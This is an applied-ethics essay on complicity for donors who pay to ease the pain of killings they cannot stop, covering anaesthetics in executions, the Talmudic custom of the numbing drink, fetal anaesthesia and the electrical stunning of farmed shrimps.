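Saying that a practice is wrong doesn't always outweigh conduct that supports it. A midwife who tells a family that cutting is wrong, and then cuts their daughter for a fee, gives them good reason to doubt her. The donor in the basic case is much easier to believe, because buying an anaesthetic is consistent with what she says. A donor who said she opposed executions but paid for a new execution chamber would be harder to believe.

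A donor also cannot undo a contribution by denouncing the practice. If her gift makes more executions possible, they remain possible after she denounces them. The Third Circuit majority mentions an earlier case about a man whose son was selling drugs from the father's trailer. Under the crack house law, the father could not escape liability by telling his son to stop if he let him stay while the selling went on. He had not approved of the drug dealing, but he had still provided the place.

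Opposing the practice publicly might still make the gift less likely to entrench it, by changing what people conclude from the gift. If people start to think that executions are painless and therefore fine, a donor who paid for the anaesthetic is well placed to tell them that the prisoner still dies, but the prison may then stop letting her help. If the prison requires her silence, she has to weigh the pain she can prevent against the good that speaking out would do, and one donor's criticism will often do very little. She could agree not to publicise her visits while refusing to praise the prison or let it use her name.

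## Anaesthetic for someone about to be killed

A donor who brings relief to condemned prisoners without endorsing the prison follows a very old custom. The Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law and debate, reports that women in ancient Jerusalem gave a numbing drink to people on their way to execution. Modern executions are harder cases because the anaesthetic is usually part of the procedure and may not work.

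### The women of Jerusalem

On folio 43a of the tractate Sanhedrin (translated on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts), Rav Hisda teaches that the court gave a condemned man a grain of frankincense in a cup of wine to confuse his mind. He cites a verse from Proverbs about giving strong drink to someone who is about to perish. According to an older tradition, prominent women of Jerusalem donated the drink and brought it themselves. The rabbis conclude that if the women don't donate it, the community must pay, because "give" is plural in the verse.

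The community also paid for the stone, sword or scarf that killed the man, since a court should not make him supply the means of his own death. My Jewish Learning's *Sanhedrin 43* explains that Maimonides, the medieval codifier of Jewish law, made the community pay too for the horse and signalling cloth that the court used to halt an execution if someone thought of a reason to acquit. In the terms used here, the women were donors and the community was the principal, so when it paid for the drink it lessened a harm that it was itself inflicting.

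Because the community had to pay if the women didn't, their gift may have changed only who bought the wine. That hardly counts against them, since the price of a cup of wine would not have paid for more executions, and the number of executions depended on verdicts anyway. The timing of the drink mattered more. A condemned man could have the procession turn back four or five times if he had a serious argument for his acquittal. If he drank the wine too early, he might lose his last chance to save himself.

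The rabbis did not treat the women as accomplices, but they did not think the executions were wrong either. Hadran, a Talmud study site, summarises Rav Nachman's teaching that "love your neighbour as yourself" requires a court to choose the quickest and least painful method. The passage is good evidence that people can value relief for someone they believe deserves to die, but we can't infer from it what a donor may do when the killing is unjust.

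*Physician Participation in Capital Punishment* (Waisel, 2007) mentions another old practice, in which condemned people and their families in medieval times bribed the executioner to make the death quick and painless. The Catholic rules on cooperation seem to forbid this, as they forbid the fee for the skilled assassin, but it is hard to believe that a mother did wrong by paying for a clean stroke of the axe. The better objection is that bribes, unlike the women's drink, give an executioner a reason to be slow and clumsy with anyone who doesn't pay.

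### When the anaesthetic fails

When American states adopted lethal injection, most of them used three drugs in sequence: a barbiturate to make the prisoner unconscious, a second drug to paralyse him and a third to stop his heart. *Lethal Injection for Execution* (Zimmers, Sheldon and colleagues, 2007) describes how casually officials chose these drugs. The Oklahoma medical examiner who selected them later said that he had done no research and had relied on his own experience as a patient. Texas and then other states copied Oklahoma.

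If the barbiturate works, the prisoner feels nothing. If it doesn't, he is awake while he suffocates and the third drug causes a burning pain, but he is paralysed and can't move or cry out. Litton (2013) explains in *Physician Participation in Executions, the Morality of Capital Punishment* that untrained staff may prepare the barbiturate badly, or the line may slip out of the vein, in which case the paralysing drug can still take effect. The people watching may not be able to tell that he is awake. A Kentucky warden whose job included checking that prisoners were unconscious admitted, "I honestly don't know what you'd look for."

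In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Baze v. Rees* (2008), nobody disputed that injecting the other two drugs into a conscious prisoner would be unconstitutional, but the parties disagreed about how likely a prisoner was to be conscious. The best-known evidence was a 2005 study in the *Lancet* by Leonidas Koniaris and colleagues. They examined autopsy results from 49 executions in four states and found that 21 of the prisoners (43 per cent) had so little barbiturate in their blood that they might have been conscious.

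Critics replied in the same journal that the samples were taken hours or even days after death. The drug passes from the blood into other tissue, so a low level in a corpse does not show that the level was low during the execution. One critic, Jonathan Groner, had reviewed the study before publication and strongly supported it. Another, Mark Heath, was the Kentucky prisoners' own expert witness. Koniaris and colleagues defended their method. The lead opinion did not settle the dispute, and Justice Breyer decided he could not give the study much weight.

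The critics gave good reasons to distrust the figure of 43 per cent, but they did not show that the anaesthetic had worked. Zimmers and Koniaris, with other researchers, later examined records made during executions. California's expert had testified that virtually every prisoner would stop breathing within a minute of receiving the barbiturate. In the eight Californian executions with usable records, some prisoners went on breathing for several minutes, in one case for nine. This suggests that the state did not understand what its drug was doing, though it doesn't prove that the prisoners were awake, since anaesthetised people can breathe. In Florida, Angel Diaz's mouth was still moving 24 minutes into his execution. The medical examiner concluded from burns on both his arms that the drugs had missed his veins.

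A donor who pays for an anaesthetic in an execution can't assume that she has bought a painless death. In the earlier calculation, the anaesthetic removed 80 per cent of the pain, and if each death counted for 10 units of harm, a 36 per cent rise in killings would cancel the benefit. If the anaesthetic fails completely in 43 per cent of executions and works perfectly in the rest, a rise of about 23 per cent would cancel it. Even that figure may be too high, because a prisoner who is awake and paralysed may suffer more than he would have under an older method.

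### Whether doctors should help

A trained anaesthetist would be much less likely to make these mistakes, so prisoners' lawyers have asked courts to require one. Waisel, who is an anaesthetist, thinks doctors should be free to take part while executions are legal and continuing. Medical Xpress (2007) quotes him as calling it "honorable" to minimise the harm to condemned people. Carlo Musso, a doctor who opposes the death penalty but has taken part in executions, argues that a doctor who refuses is abandoning a dying patient.

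The ethicists Lawrence Nelson and Brandon Ashby would let each doctor decide whether to take part in lethal injections. The Hastings Center's *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned* (2011) summarises their case, which rests partly on the likelihood that executions will continue whatever doctors decide. They also deny that doctors alone should settle what medicine is for. *Should Physicians Participate in State-Ordered Executions?* (Boehnlein, 2013) explains that people who hold this view cite assisted suicide, on which doctors disagree with one another and with their professional bodies.

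The American Medical Association forbids its members to take part in executions. *Lethal Injection and Physicians*, a 2007 article by Black and Sade, argues that doctors must help people and not harm them, and that an execution harms the prisoner "without offsetting benefit". That is true compared with letting him live, but the doctor cannot choose that, and a painless execution benefits him compared with a painful one.

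Robert Truog and Troyen Brennan object instead that taking part puts medical skill at the service of the state and its criminal justice system. Boehnlein reports that Truog thinks a doctor could join a firing squad as a citizen but could not give a lethal injection as a doctor. This is consistent because the objection is to the use of medicine, not to the killing. The objection therefore doesn't apply to a donor who isn't a doctor, unless she pays a doctor to do what the profession forbids.

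Boehnlein adds that the prisoner has not consented. Litton has a good answer, which is to let him choose whether a doctor watches over the anaesthetic. The prisoner has not chosen his execution, but a dying patient has not chosen her disease either, and she can still choose what her doctor does about it.

Zivot (2012), in *The absence of cruelty is not the presence of humanness*, argues that if the death penalty is not cruel, it needs no improvement, and if it is cruel, adjusting the drugs will not make it humane. But a punishment can hurt less and still be cruel, and the person undergoing it has good reason to care how much it hurts. Zivot is more persuasive when he questions how much doctors add. Other people can insert a needle or comfort a frightened man, and no anaesthetic removes the dread of the preceding weeks. He also suggests that seeing a doctor in the execution chamber might take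 away a prisoner's last hope of a better society. Musso's patients may feel the opposite, which is another reason to ask them.

The AMA makes a distinction that is useful for donors. It allows a doctor to give a tranquilliser to a prisoner who asks for one while awaiting execution. But it forbids doctors to prescribe or give tranquillisers as part of the execution, as American Medical News (2004) explains. The pill could be identical, but the first doctor is treating a frightened man at his own request, while the second is carrying out a step in the state's plan to kill him. The women of Jerusalem were closer to the first doctor when they brought the drink themselves, and closer to the second if they only supplied it for the court to give.

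The AMA has applied the ban much more widely than this. Russell Bucklew, a prisoner in Missouri, had blood-filled tumours and feared that a lethal injection would make him choke on his own blood, so he asked to die by gas. The state argued that he had to show how the two methods compared. Zivot, his medical expert, refused to compare them. The AMA supported his refusal, telling the court that such testimony would itself be participation in an execution (Henry, *AMA to Supreme Court*). In 2019 Bucklew lost five to four because he had not shown that gas would be significantly less painful.

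We can't know whether a doctor's comparison would have changed the result. But a rule meant to stop doctors from harming prisoners kept evidence from a prisoner who wanted it. The AMA had already accepted that a prisoner's request can justify giving him a sedative, so it is hard to see why his request for testimony should not count.

### Why the justice of the punishment matters

Most writers on both sides try to discuss doctors' participation in executions without deciding whether the death penalty is wrong. Litton thinks this is impossible. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan says whether doctors may take part depends on "where, how, and for what reasons" a state executes people, and Robert Veatch thinks the morality of the punishment settles the question completely.

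Litton starts with a common objection, that doctors make executions look respectable. A 1994 report by Human Rights Watch and medical groups suggested that this, more than reducing pain, was the doctors' real purpose. Litton points out that the objection assumes executions are wrong. If justice required them, it would be good for doctors to make the public more comfortable with them. If executions are unjust, a doctor who intentionally assists one is complicit and needs a justification.

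Unlike Veatch, Litton thinks an anaesthetist who believes executions are wrong may have a good enough reason to help at one. He compares her to a gynaecologist in an imagined society that requires brides, but not grooms, to be virgins. A woman asks the gynaecologist for surgery that will make her appear to be a virgin, because her relatives may kill her if she doesn't. The surgery helps to sustain an unjust custom, but the doctor may perform it to save the woman's life. The anaesthetist has to weigh how unjust executions are against how much pain she would prevent, and Litton says there is no formula for this.

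Litton argues that legislators who support the death penalty should require trained medical staff, since they have no good reason to leave prisoners at risk of agony. Legislators who oppose it, he thinks, face a harder choice. He wants medical organisations to keep their bans, partly because the bans protect trust in anaesthetists by showing the public that a doctor who helps with executions is not typical. But he would not have medical boards punish a doctor who takes part to prevent pain. In a survey he cites, 41 per cent of doctors said they would perform at least one of the acts the AMA prohibits.

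Litton is right about doctors who assist, but his account of complicity is too broad to apply to every donor. He borrows it from criminal law, where even trivial help or moral support can make someone an accomplice. A donor who pays for a tranquilliser given in the prisoner's cell doesn't assist the execution, and if she pays quietly she gives it no moral support. We stipulated that the killing in the basic case is wrong, and the donor is still not complicit in it. The injustice of the punishment affects her responsibility only if her gift contributes to the punishment.

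### The drug makers' dilemma

Companies that make barbiturates have mostly refused to supply them for executions. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Glossip v. Gross* (2015) describes how opponents of the death penalty pressed manufacturers to keep their drugs out of executions, after which Oklahoma switched to a different sedative. The Intercept (2015) called the new combinations that states tried "human experimentation". It also noted that the shortages had led most states to stop using the paralysing drug, which it considered a good result. But this did not last everywhere, since Michael Dorf's 2024 column for Verdict describes protocols in many jurisdictions that still include a paralytic.

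Dorf opposes the death penalty, and the shortages present him with a dilemma about whether an opponent of executions should ask the companies to sell barbiturates for them. A large dose of a barbiturate may be the least painful method available. By withholding it, the companies avoid taking part in executions, but they may leave prisoners to die by a more painful method.

Dorf considers one answer, that the companies should refuse on principle to sell the drug. A conscientious objector may refuse to fight even though the army will call up someone else. That is a good reply to a company that says a rival would sell the same drug. But the argument for selling is that nobody else will and prisoners will suffer as a result, whereas the objector's refusal doesn't make the war crueller.

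The companies have a better reply. When a barbiturate is used alone, the pain relief cannot be separated from the killing, because the same drug makes the prisoner unconscious and then kills him. A company that sold it for this purpose would be supplying the means of execution, like the donor who buys a machine that stuns and kills in one operation. Such a sale needs a strong justification. In the three-drug method, the company would be selling only the anaesthetic, but for use as a step in the killing. A refusal to supply the tranquilliser that a prisoner asks for in his cell would be much harder to defend.

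Refusing can also save lives if a state has no other way to execute people. *Lethal Injection Is Not Humane* (2007), an editorial in PLoS Medicine, makes a similar argument about doctors. It accepts that some prisoners might have suffered because professionals refused to help, but argues that the refusals had also pushed courts to re-examine lethal injection. It declines to encourage research to improve the method. This argument was reasonable at the time, because about a dozen states had suspended lethal injections, but it became weaker a year later when the Supreme Court upheld Kentucky's protocol.

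States have since found methods that need no barbiturate. In 2022 staff in Alabama tried for four hours to insert an intravenous line into Kenneth Smith and failed, and in January 2024 the state killed him with nitrogen, which deprives a person of oxygen. Supporters had predicted a quick death. Verdict quotes witnesses who reported that he "shook and writhed" for more than two minutes. Alabama's attorney general called the execution humane, and by the end of 2025 the state had killed six more people with nitrogen and Louisiana had killed one. South Carolina shot three prisoners in 2025. Idaho passed a law that year to make the firing squad its main method from July 2026, and Prison Legal News reported in May 2026 that the state was moving closer to using it.

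These changes make the companies' refusal less likely to prevent an execution. Some nitrogen suppliers have also refused to sell it for executions, but a state can't run out of rifles in the same way. If refusing no longer saves anyone, a company's main reason to refuse is to avoid taking part in the killing.

Selling the anaesthetic is also less certain to spare prisoners pain than it once seemed. In January 2025 the US Justice Department withdrew the federal government's single-barbiturate protocol because it was not confident that the drug avoided unnecessary suffering. In 2017 Justice Sotomayor had cited several studies to argue that shooting is much less painful than lethal injection as Alabama practised it. Dorf accepts that she may be right, but adds that many prisoners fear what bullets would do to their bodies. Someone who wants to reduce a prisoner's suffering therefore has to consider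 that fear as well as physical pain.

### Anaesthetic before an abortion

Some opponents of abortion have tried to require anaesthetic for the fetus. In their view, they are trying to relieve the pain of a killing they have failed to prevent, which puts them in a position like the donor's. Montana's legislature passed such a bill in 2015 for abortions from 20 weeks of pregnancy, but Governor Steve Bullock vetoed it. Utah enacted a similar law in 2016, with exceptions for some medical emergencies.

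Frances Kissling, a Catholic supporter of abortion rights, has accused abortion opponents who back fetal anaesthetic of cooperating in what they call evil. They have a good reply to the charge of formal cooperation, which is that they do not want any abortion to happen and would be delighted if the anaesthetic went unused. Whether the law itself helps with abortions depends on its wording. By Watt's distinction, a law that forbids abortion without anaesthetic is easier to defend than one that sets out how to perform an abortion.

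Some opponents of abortion worry instead that anaesthetic might make late abortions seem more acceptable. The law might equally lead people to think of the fetus as a victim, which may be one reason other opponents support it. Neither effect is easy to measure. A campaigner who supports anaesthetic mainly to change how people see the fetus has a weaker claim to be acting out of mercy, and owes women an honest account of the medical evidence.

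Supporters of abortion rights may also have a reason to want anaesthetic. Sherry Colb and Michael Dorf argue in *Beating Hearts* that a being has moral claims on us once it can have experiences. On that view, a fetus that can feel pain has some claim to relief even if the woman is entitled to end the pregnancy. Someone who accepts both points doesn't have to worry about complicity, because they don't think the abortion is wrong. They still have to consider whether the fetus feels anything and what burden the treatment would place on the woman.

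Medical bodies doubt that a fetus can feel pain at 20 weeks. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists holds that it cannot until at least 24 weeks, because the necessary brain connections have not developed. Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists concluded in 2022 that pain was unlikely before 28 weeks. Stuart Derbyshire and John Bockmann, who disagree with each other about abortion, argued in 2020 that the evidence no longer rules out a simple, unreflective kind of pain between 12 and 24 weeks. Much of the disagreement is about whether pain requires a working cortex, so measuring how a fetus reacts to a needle will not settle it.

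Uncertainty alone wouldn't be a reason to withhold a harmless drug. But doctors can only reach the fetus through the woman's body, and heavier sedation or an extra injection may add to her risk. In the basic case, the anaesthetic burdens only the donor, who pays for it. Here the woman bears the risk, and a legislator who requires the treatment imposes it on her whether or not she agrees. The stronger proposal is to tell her honestly about the evidence and let her choose.

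### Five features that support the donor

The donor in the basic case has five advantages that donors in these harder cases often lack. The victim would want the anaesthetic, it is separable from the killing, it doesn't lead to more killings, no professional duty forbids it, and it doesn't hide cruelty from observers.

| | The women's drink | Anaesthetist in a three-drug execution | Company selling a barbiturate for executions | Fetal anaesthetic |
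|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the victim want it? | Probably, if it came late enough | Some prisoners would | Some would, if the alternative is worse | Nobody can ask; depends on whether the fetus can feel pain |
| Is it separable? | Yes, if the women brought it themselves | No, it is a step in the procedure | No, if the same drug also kills | Usually, but it involves the woman's body |
| Does it add no killings? | Almost certainly | Uncertain | Doubtful if the state has no other method | Probably |
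| Is it free of any professional ban? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, but doctors have duties to the woman |
| Does it leave cruelty visible? | Mostly | Not if a paralytic follows | Depends on the protocol | Few people observe in any case |

To find out how much each feature matters, we can take them away from the basic case one at a time.

Suppose the victim doesn't want the anaesthetic. In Mark's Gospel, soldiers offer Jesus wine mixed with myrrh before they crucify him, and he refuses it. A donor who pays for such an offer has done nothing wrong, because the victim can turn it down. But if the third person injects him against his will, the donor has paid for someone to take away his last hour of consciousness. She has wronged him, though she still isn't complicit in the killing. So whether she should pay depends heavily on the victim's wishes, but her responsibility for his death hardly does.

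The anaesthetic is less clearly separable from the death in an execution than in the basic case. The opinions in *Baze* record that in Kentucky a doctor waited nearby to help revive the prisoner if a last-minute reprieve arrived. A prisoner who had received only the barbiturate might therefore have survived, as the victim in the basic case would if the killer changed his mind. In that sense the anaesthetic was separable from the death. But it was also the first step in the state's procedure, so on Kutz's account the person who gave it took part in the killing. A donor who pays for that step needs a justification, which sparing the prisoner agony may well provide.

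Her defence is much weaker if the gift adds killings. The earlier donor, who supplied a prison with the anaesthetic it legally needed and couldn't get elsewhere, spared nobody a painful execution, since without her there would have been no executions. Her gift also lacks the first advantage, because hardly any prisoner would want a drug that makes his own execution possible. Even a compassionate motive would not make this gift a good one. The case would be different if the state were about to switch to a painful method anyway, but the donor would need good evidence of that before she paid.

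A professional ban matters less. If the only person who can give the anaesthetic safely is a doctor whose profession forbids it, the donor is paying her to break a rule, and she may lose her membership or reputation. The donor should take that seriously, particularly if the doctor needs the money. But the rule doesn't turn the anaesthetic into a contribution to the killing. If a nurse from outside the profession, or the victim's brother, could give it just as safely, the objection would disappear, even though nothing would have changed for the victim or the killer. The ban is mainly a reason to choose someone else to give the drug, and a weak reason to leave the victim in pain if there is nobody else.

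Finally, the gift may hide cruelty. People could criticise Alabama's use of nitrogen because they had seen Smith writhe. If he had been paralysed, they might have reported a peaceful death, and later prisoners would have had less evidence to take to court. This is another reason not to pay for a paralytic. Paying for the anaesthetic is harder to judge when the state insists on following it with a paralytic, because the donor can't tell whether her gift has worked. If the state also refuses to have someone competent monitor the prisoner, she may be paying only for the appearance of a painless death.

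## Paying for stunning before slaughter

Donors to the UK charity Shrimp Welfare Project pay for machines that give farmed shrimps an electric shock before slaughter. Scientists are unsure whether a shrimp that lies still after the shock is unconscious, so these donors face much the same problem as a donor who can't tell whether a paralysed prisoner is awake. Even if the machines work, the donors are equipping companies that kill shrimps for sale, which makes their position more complicated than the donor's in the basic case.

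### How the programme works

Most farms kill shrimps in ice slurry, a mixture of ice and water, or leave them to suffocate in air. The charity wants farms to stun the shrimps first, so that they are unconscious when they go into the slurry and die there.

According to Shrimp Welfare Project's *Humane Slaughter Initiative*, the charity buys the stunner and lets a producer use it indefinitely. The producer pays the freight and import duties and promises to stun at least 1,900 tonnes of shrimps a year. It must also meet welfare standards such as not cutting off shrimps' eyestalks, which some farms do to increase egg production. A buyer, such as a supermarket or its supplier, agrees to give priority to producers that stun. The charity still owns the stunner and can take it back if the producer breaks the terms.

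An older Global Seafood Alliance trade article, *UK-based Shrimp Welfare Project believes humane slaughter will play a large role*, gives the price of a stunner as $60,000 to $80,000. *Theory of Change Table* (2025), from Animal Charity Evaluators, which reviews and recommends charities, treats 1,800 tonnes as about 120 million shrimps. At those prices, a machine that stuns 1,800 tonnes in its first year costs less than a tenth of a cent per shrimp that year.

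Shrimp Welfare Project recently signed its 30th stunner agreement, according to SeafoodSource's *UK nonprofit ensuring viability of shrimp welfare commitments through electrical stunner agreements*. In December 2025, when it had 26 agreements, the charity expected them to cover about 4.5 billion shrimps a year once every machine was running (Shrimp Welfare Project, 2025). That is about 1 per cent of the roughly 440 billion that farms produce each year. Machines take time to arrive, and at the time of Animal Charity Evaluators' *Shrimp Welfare Project* (2025), the charity had delivered eight of the 17 stunners it had agreed to provide.

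### Whether a still shrimp is unconscious

The most direct evidence comes from *Behavioural and neurological profiles after electrical stunning and cold shock* (2026). Somerville, Ellis and colleagues at the University of Stirling recorded the brain activity of whiteleg shrimps, the main farmed species. They put some shrimps straight into ice slurry and gave others an electric shock in water first. They counted a shrimp as insensible once the total power of its brain signal fell below 10 per cent of its earlier level.

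Some of the stunned shrimps flipped their tails when they reached the ice, most often after five-second shocks at lower voltages and less often after 20-second shocks at higher ones. Somerville and colleagues could confirm insensibility only in the stunned shrimps that did not react to the cold. They concluded that shrimps should be put in ice after the shock, and that if a shrimp does not flip its tail there, this is a sign that the stun has worked.

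*Towards 'humane' shrimp slaughter*, a review by Blary, Reverchon-Billot and colleagues, highlights a more troubling result from the same study. Six shrimps received a five-second shock and then stayed in the tank. They stopped moving at once. Their brain activity rose for about 20 seconds and then did not differ significantly from normal, although they still lay motionless. If those shrimps were awake, the shock had left them conscious but unable to move, like a prisoner given the paralysing drug after the anaesthetic has failed. Blary and colleagues suggest that being unable to react could itself add to an animal's distress.

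They also question the tail-flip test. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, shrimps' abdomens flipped in ice slurry even after being separated from the rest of the body, so a flip may be a reflex that doesn't involve the brain. Nobody has shown that a shrimp whose brain signal falls below 10 per cent has lost consciousness.

It is also unclear how much stunning improves on very cold ice. Without a shock, shrimps reached the 10 per cent mark in about four minutes at −2.5 °C and nine minutes at 0 °C. At 2.5 to 5 °C, four of the five shrimps took 28 minutes and the fifth didn't reach it. Blary and colleagues think well-kept ice might do nearly as well as a shock followed by ice. But a tropical farm would probably struggle to keep slurry below freezing while adding tonnes of warm shrimps, so ice that cold may not be a realistic alternative.

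The charity is more confident. Shrimp Welfare Project's *What is Humane Slaughter for Shrimp?* describes the Stirling study as finding that a shock followed by ice is the most humane way to kill shrimps. It adds that, from what the charity has seen on farms, stunning could make them unconscious within one or two seconds. People on a farm can see whether shrimps are moving but not their brain activity, and the Stirling results give good reason not to infer brain activity from movement. Shrimp Welfare Project's *Assessing Humane Stunning Methods for Shrimp*, which summarises a review the charity commissioned, is more careful, judging stunning more promising than chilling but leaving open which settings work for which species.

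Animal Charity Evaluators thinks there is a small risk that the programme increases suffering, more likely because farms use the machines badly than because stunning can't work. That seems fair, although the Stirling groups were so small that the size of the risk is hard to judge. A strong shock followed quickly by ice probably spares shrimps some pain, but a weak one may only keep them still.

It is also uncertain whether shrimps feel pain. British law has recognised them as sentient since 2022, but the scientific report behind the law found insufficient evidence of sentience in this family of shrimps. If shrimps feel nothing, donors are wasting their money, but they are probably not accomplices to a wrong, because it is hard to see how killing such an animal would wrong it.

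### The argument from the lobsters

The case of the 150 lobsters and the penny comes from the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who imagines that the penny repairs a broken anaesthetising machine. He thinks giving a penny to the Shrimp Welfare Project does as much for 150 shrimps. In an earlier post, *The Best Charity Isn't What You Think*, he used 1,500 shrimps and a dollar, and pointed out that the machine would help another 1,500 every year.

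The number in the lobster case is larger because it counts more years. A $70,000 machine that stuns 120 million shrimps a year stuns about 17 per penny in its first year, so it has to run for nearly nine years to reach 150 per penny. This estimate leaves out the charity's other costs and assumes that every stun works. But even a true figure of ten shrimps per penny would hardly weaken his argument.

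Adelstein wants to show that people should give. To answer the charge of complicity, a donor needs only to show that she may:

1. A person may pay to anaesthetise a victim she cannot save.
2. Stunning a shrimp before slaughter is like anaesthetising that victim in every way that matters.
3. So a person may pay for stunning.

The basic case supports the first premise, so a critic will usually attack the claim that the two cases are alike. The lobster case makes that claim look easier to defend than it is, because the case leaves out who owns the machine, who will run it and whether the restaurant will sell more lobster once it works.

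### How far stunning resembles the anaesthetic

Two of the five features that support the donor in the basic case also apply fairly clearly to stunning. No professional code forbids it, and a shrimp that can suffer would be better off with a stun that works. The other three are less clear, because stunning may not be separable from the killing, may add deaths and may make cruelty less visible.

In the basic case a third person gives the anaesthetic, but here the killer's staff run the stunner. They might set it too low or leave it off when they are in a hurry. The charity can reclaim a machine only if it discovers the problem, so it plans to bring in outside verification. Misuse mainly reduces how much pain the gift prevents, and doesn't make the donor a contributor to deaths that would have happened anyway.

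Giving equipment to a killer can also free up money for more killing, as the gift of anaesthetic to the prison did. But a free stunner saves a producer money only if the producer would otherwise have bought one. Animal Charity Evaluators found that only one producer had joined without pressure from a retailer, even though the machines were free, so few of the early members could have been planning to buy their own.

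That may be changing. All 11 major British supermarkets now have shrimp welfare commitments with deadlines, and a producer that must stun to keep its customers would have to buy a machine if nobody gave it one. The charity's chief executive, Andrés Jiménez Zorrilla, told Global Seafood Alliance that stunning would become a condition of entry to some markets, and urged producers to get stunners while they were free. For a producer in that position, the gift saves about $70,000. That is less than four cents a kilo over 1,900 tonnes in the first year, and much less over the machine's life, so it probably won't add many shrimps to the harvest. But the donor also prevents little pain, since the producer would have stunned the shrimps without her.

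The promise to stun at least 1,900 tonnes of shrimps a year is awkward because it can give a producer a reason to kill more of them. Similarly, if a donor gave a prison anaesthetic for executions on condition that it used at least 100 doses a year, she would give it a reason to execute 100 people. The charity only wants to avoid wasting an expensive machine, and a large producer can keep the promise by stunning more of the shrimps it already kills. But a producer just below the minimum has a reason to expand. C.P. Viet Nam made a better kind of promise when it agreed to stun all the whiteleg shrimps it harvests for the British market, because it could keep that promise even if it harvested none.

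The stunner is also part of the production line. We tested whether the anaesthetic was separable from the killing by imagining that the killer changed his mind, and the Stirling researchers nearly ran that test. In one of their trials, every shrimp that received a five-second shock and stayed out of the ice recovered within three minutes, so a mild stun is separable from the killing. Stronger shocks made shrimp insensible more reliably, but Blary and colleagues report that the strongest seem to have killed shrimp within two hours. A donor may therefore have to choose between a stun that is clearly separate from the killing and one that reliably makes the shrimp insensible.

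The charity has considered developing a machine that stuns and kills in one step, which would remove the risk that shrimps wake up in the ice. This might well be kinder, but someone who paid for it would need the same justification as the donor who replaced the killer's slow machine.

Stunning may also help producers sell shrimps. Ismael Wong, who runs Seajoy, a large producer in Central America, told SeafoodSource that his stunned shrimps had better texture, fewer defects and a longer shelf life, and that his customers now advertise the slaughter method. The number of deaths stays the same if buyers only move their orders to Seajoy from other farms, but rises if better shrimps lead people to eat more of them. Wong's experience is evidence that buyers move their orders, but it provides little evidence about whether people eat more shrimps.

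If life on a shrimp farm is bad, the break-even reasoning for animals bred for slaughter implies that a fairly small rise in the number of shrimps farmed could cancel the benefit of stunning. Stunning improves only the end of that life. In *The "Crazy Shrimp Activists" Are Badly Wrong* (2025), the animal rights activist Wayne Hsiung says that about half of farmed shrimps die before slaughter. If he is right, for each extra shrimp that reaches a stunner, roughly one more dies earlier of something else.

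Finally, stunning might ease consumers' consciences. The charity surveyed 400 people in Britain and the European Union, who said that shrimps were sentient and that they would pay more for humanely slaughtered ones. Some of them may eat fewer shrimps now because they dislike how the animals die. But Linda Wood, who manages fish sourcing at Marks & Spencer, thinks the pressure for stunning comes more from retailers than from shoppers, who assume the shop already has high standards. If she is right, shoppers don't have much guilt to relieve. Testing this would require studies of complacency rather than surveys of what people say they would pay.

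The two cases therefore differ in at least one way that matters. The argument still supports a narrower conclusion, that a person may pay for stunning if it works, it adds few deaths and the machine does not do the killing.

### Stunning credits

In 2025 the charity proposed a way to pay for stunning without supplying more machines. Many producers stun only the amount they promised and could easily stun more, but their other buyers don't ask for it. Some supermarkets want stunned shrimps but can't easily change suppliers. Under the proposal, sensors on a stunner would record each batch and generate credits by weight. A supermarket could buy the credits to support its welfare commitment, while the shrimps went to whoever had ordered them. The charity would be the first buyer of credits. It borrowed the idea from a scheme for cage-free eggs in Asia. By late 2025 it had put the proposal on hold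 while it worked on the evidence for stunning.

A credit that pays a farm more than stunning costs is a subsidy for producing shrimps. Suppose a kilo of shrimps costs $10 to produce, stunning it costs another 10 cents and a credit pays 11 cents. The farm wouldn't breed shrimps just to earn credits, because it would lose $9.99 on every kilo it couldn't sell. But it would earn an extra cent on every kilo it did sell, or an extra 40 cents if credits paid 50. The scheme would need to keep the price of credits close to the cost of stunning, but a price that low may not persuade many farms to take part.

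Farms could also cheat by putting dead shrimps through the stunner. If the scheme paid per shrimp instead of per kilo, it would reward farms for harvesting more, smaller animals.

Credits would connect the donor more closely to the killing than buying a stunner does, because the farm would receive more money when it kills and stuns more shrimps. A stunner costs her the same however many the farm kills. Credits could also hide cruelty, since a supermarket might truthfully advertise that it supports stunning while selling shrimps that suffocated on a different farm. The charity wants retailers to word their claims accurately, but a shopper in a hurry is unlikely to notice the difference between supporting stunning and selling stunned shrimps.

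### The donor and the shopper

On the figures above, a kilo of shrimps is about 67 animals. The shopper who buys it pays for the feed, the harvest and the killing. Farms would close if all such shoppers stopped buying, but they would keep killing shrimps with ice if donors stopped giving.

One kilo rarely changes how many shrimps a farm raises, but that doesn't excuse the shopper, just as the bandits couldn't excuse themselves by pointing to a single bean. On average, her purchase adds some deaths, though probably fewer than 67, because if she bought nothing, the price would fall slightly and other people would buy a little more.

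Choosing stunned shrimps may make the shopper's purchase less bad, but her money still pays for killing, as the skilled assassin's fee does. The shopper and the donor would also have different grounds for complaint. The shopper could complain if the farm took her money and sent no shrimps. The donor could complain if the farm never used the stunner, but not if it shut down and returned the stunner to the charity.

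Some donors also eat prawns. Someone who buys a kilo of prawns and gives $10 towards a stunner may pay to stun about 17,000 shrimps a year, which could easily do more good than her meal does harm. But her gift doesn't reduce her part in the deaths of the prawns she ate, because it helped other animals. A critic who eats prawns is more complicit in the killing of prawns than a donor who only pays for stunning.

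### Partners in exploitation

The law professor Gary Francione, who runs Abolitionist Approach and doesn't eat prawns himself, argues that campaigners who negotiate welfare reforms with animal industries become their partners in exploitation. In his view, most reforms make animal use more efficient and reassure the public, while animals remain property. He thinks campaigners should promote veganism instead.

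Some of what the Shrimp Welfare Project does fits his description. It calls producers its partners and tells them they can set themselves apart as "leaders in the global market". In a press release, one of its officers spoke of bringing "more ethically farmed shrimps to consumers worldwide". Many customers will hear that as a recommendation, though it might mean only that farms treat the shrimps less badly than before.

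The programme fits his claim about efficiency less well. Wong reports a better product, but if stunning were plainly profitable, more producers would have bought machines themselves. Nearly all the producers that joined were under pressure from a retailer and had a charity paying for the machines.

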